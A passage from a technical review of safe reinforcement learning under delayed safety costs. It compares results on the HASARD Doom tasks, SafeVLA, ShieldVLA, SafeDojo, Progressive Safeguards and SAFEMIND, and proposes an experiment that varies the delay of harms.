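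In a stricter version of the tasks, a single violation ends the episode or wipes out much of the agent's progress. Here, an agent trained with the learned multiplier and a budget of zero earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks, because it mostly did nothing.

### Precautions that pay off later

A human player earned more than PID control on all six tasks at the hardest level, and about three times as much in Armament Burden and Remedy Rush. Tomilin and colleagues attribute much of the player's advantage at higher levels to strategies that no agent learned. For example, a player can discard heavy weapons far from the delivery zone, fetch night-vision goggles before collecting items in a room that periodically goes dark, or push barrels away from bystanders before shooting them.

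Like turning off the burner, these precautions take time now and help later. But they are weak evidence about delayed costs, because the player could use all of Doom's controls and presumably recognised goggles and explosive barrels, whereas the agents had fewer controls and had to discover every precaution by trial and error.

The agents' training settings also gave more weight to consequences that came soon after an action. The discount factor was 0.99 per decision, κ was 0.95, and training segments were 32 decisions long, which is less than four seconds of play. An event 32 decisions after an action counts at only 14% of its full weight in the action's advantage estimate. That is enough to link firing a rocket to its impact, but a harm 300 decisions later could affect the estimate only through the critic.

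Tomilin and colleagues tested how much the difficulty of interpreting images matters, though they didn't compare agents with and without a memory. Giving each type of object a single uniform colour raised PID control's reward by 21% in Armament Burden. Giving the agent the distance to every point in the image raised plain PPO's reward by 34% in Precipice Plunge. Part of the difficulty of visual tasks therefore comes from interpreting images, rather than from delay or memory.

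### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains such models with the CMDP method. Its test tasks, called Safety-CHORES, require a simulated mobile robot to navigate homes and handle objects. The hazards include corners, blind spots, dangerous equipment and collections of fragile objects. Most of these cause damage on contact or soon after. A blind spot can also test memory if the robot saw an obstacle that is no longer in the camera's view.

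*SafeVLA* reports a cumulative cost 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, the previous best method, and a success rate 3.85% higher. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) later retested SafeVLA alongside their own method. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot completed the task without any safety violation. The table shows results over 200 episodes per task.

| Method | Navigation: success / cost | Fetching an object: success / cost |
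|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45% / 13.2 | 15% / 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59% / 1.8 | 34% / 9.0 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% / 1.4 | 49% / 5.5 |

SafeVLA cut safety costs by 86% in navigation, close to the original figure, but by only 36% when the robot also had to fetch an object. The comparison isn't exact because the original figure measures the reduction relative to a different method.

ShieldVLA needs only one label per training episode, marking whether anything unsafe happened. A separate vision-language model rates every image for dangers such as fragile objects, and a simple statistical fit to the episode labels converts the ratings into a safety margin. A critic then learns the reachability value from these margins. Training follows the task reward alone in states the critic rates as safe, and in all other states it ignores the reward and makes the robot's actions safer according to the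 critic.

Tayal and Nambi also tested the same critic with an ordinary penalty and a learned multiplier, to separate the effect of this switch from that of the critic. On another navigation task, the penalty version succeeded in 33% of episodes with a safety cost of 7.8, while the switch version succeeded in 54% with a cost of 6.9. The switch therefore improved success much more than it reduced cost.

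A vision-language model might help with the burner, because its training data probably include a lot about kitchen fires. It could rate a lit, unattended burner as dangerous before the robot has ever caused a fire. But ShieldVLA's critic rates each state from the current image, so it would miss the danger once the burner was out of view. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that the critic needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

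A change in how a scene looks can also make a trained robot less safe, even when the hazards stay the same. When the researchers changed the colours in the fetching task, SafeVLA's cost rose from 9.0 to 15.1 and ShieldVLA's from 5.5 to 6.2.

### Training inside imagined video

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a learned world model, which generates video of what would happen after each movement. Its tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of tasks in which a robot arm must move household objects without touching an obstacle. The world model and the network that predicts contact learn from 1,500 recorded episodes per group of tasks, half of them with collisions, so harm is common in the data.

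For each starting image, the robot's policy produces 16 imagined episodes. The contact network estimates the probability that the robot will touch the obstacle on each of the next eight movements. An episode's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. A multiplier rises when the average cost across the 16 episodes exceeds a budget of 0.2.

The table gives the share of test episodes in which the robot completed the task without touching the obstacle, for obstacles close to the target object. All three methods start from the same model, trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations.

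| Group of tasks | Longest imagined episode | Imitation only | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 240 steps | 22.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% |
| Goal | 240 steps | 73.5% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Object | 240 steps | 26.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| Long | 512 steps | 34.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% |

SafeDojo averaged 53.3% over the four groups and SafeVLA averaged 45.0%, but SafeDojo did no better than imitation on the longest tasks. When the researchers moved the obstacles further along the robot's path without retraining, the two methods' averages were almost identical, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On real robots, over ten trials of each of five tasks, SafeDojo completed 70% of trials safely and SafeVLA completed 36%.

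The longest tasks require two placements instead of one, so their length may not be the only reason for the missing gain. However, *SafeDojo* warns that prediction errors build up over long imagined episodes and make cost estimates less reliable. The contact network was also least accurate on the Long tasks, where it rated a step with contact as riskier than one without in 91% of random pairs, compared with 97% on the Spatial tasks.

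SafeDojo compares the 16 episodes with one another instead of using a critic. It gives every action in an episode the same score, so an early mistake counts as much as a late one. In the burner example, though, the fire would lower the score for the housework as much as for leaving the burner on.

Two other design choices would work against it. If a fire adds a cost of 1 on a single step, the average of the 16 highest values is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the budget of 0.2. The multiplier would therefore fall to zero even if every episode ended in a fire. The world model also generates each set of eight images from five earlier ones. Once the burner is missing from those five, they contain no sign that it is still on.

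### Rules that people supply

An agent can use a memory that a person has designed instead of learning what to remember. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses a finite-state machine, a small program, to track which relevant events have occurred. In its ViZDoom test, lava is unsafe until the agent has picked up a shield, and a door to an enemy is unsafe until the agent has both a shield and a weapon. Training begins with simple prohibitions and gradually introduces these exceptions.

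Over ten runs, the agent earned about as much reward as one trained without safety rules and had the fewest violations of the four methods tested, which included intrinsic fear. Omi and colleagues present these results only as graphs and don't give the episode length. They report a similar outcome in a test inspired by Minecraft, but that test uses a small grid and no images.

An agent may pass the shield many steps before it reaches the lava, so it benefits from remembering whether it picked up the shield. But it can still avoid harm at the last moment by staying out of the lava, so the decisive action and the penalty fall on the same step.

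Omi and colleagues also state a theorem that any penalty below the ordinary reward makes the best policy as safe as possible. This conflicts with the penalty bound of Thomas and colleagues, which grows exponentially with the delay. The theorem's proof treats the penalty as if it applied from the first step of every unsafe episode, so it leaves out the delay and any reward the agent earns before the violation. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a small penalty for the burner.

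*SAFEMIND* (2025) tests whether agents based on language models obey safety rules, including rules with time limits, such as turning off a stove within two steps. An agent gets one image and a written instruction and produces a list of actions, which another language model judges for safety. The agent doesn't carry out the plan or learn from any harm, so there are no episodes or safety costs in the usual sense.

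In 750 of the benchmark's 5,558 examples, the instruction states the safety rule. On these, six agents, all using the language model GPT-4o, did worst on time limits. The best agent obeyed 84% of time limits, compared with 96% of rules about forbidden situations and 98% of rules about the order of actions. The weakest obeyed 20%, 48% and 44%. The paper suggests two causes: language models miscount steps, and a plan with a few large steps can turn into many small actions, exceeding a time limit it seemed to meet. When the best agent had to recognise a danger in the image, it produced a safe plan in 73% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

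None of these agents had to discover a rule from a harm that appears hundreds of steps later.

### An experiment that varies the delay

None of these tests changes the delay between a safety cost and its cause while keeping everything else the same. Tomilin and colleagues compare HASARD with seven other benchmarks, including Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium, on properties such as image input and partial observation, but not on delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues varied the delay of rewards in their experiments on RUDDER, but not the delay of safety costs.

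The simplest experiment would delay the cost of each harmful item in Remedy Rush until H decisions after the agent picks it up, with H set to 0, 10, 30, 100 or 300. Every episode would end with 300 extra decisions without items or rewards, so that all costs are recorded before it ends. The undiscounted cost of any given behaviour, the budget and the best policy would then be the same for every H, so any systematic difference in the results would come from learning.

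In half the runs, the image would also show how many doses of poison had yet to take effect. The best actions don't depend on this number, so it wouldn't directly help the policy, but it would let the critic predict a late cost from the current image. If agents kept to the budget with this display but not without it, the main obstacle would be memory. If they failed in both cases as H grew, the long horizon would be a problem too.

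A second series could test the effect of rarity by making only 1 in 100 of the harmful items poisonous and giving each poisonous item a cost of 100. The average cost would stay the same, but the agent would encounter a hundredth as many harms.

Researchers could compare a fixed penalty, a learned multiplier, PID control and cost redistribution by counting how many harmful items each agent picks up before it keeps to the budget. The first series would need 200 training runs, with five runs of each method for every combination of five delays and two versions of the display. A standard HASARD run takes about two hours on one machine, so the series would take roughly 17 days, plus any extra time for cost redistribution.
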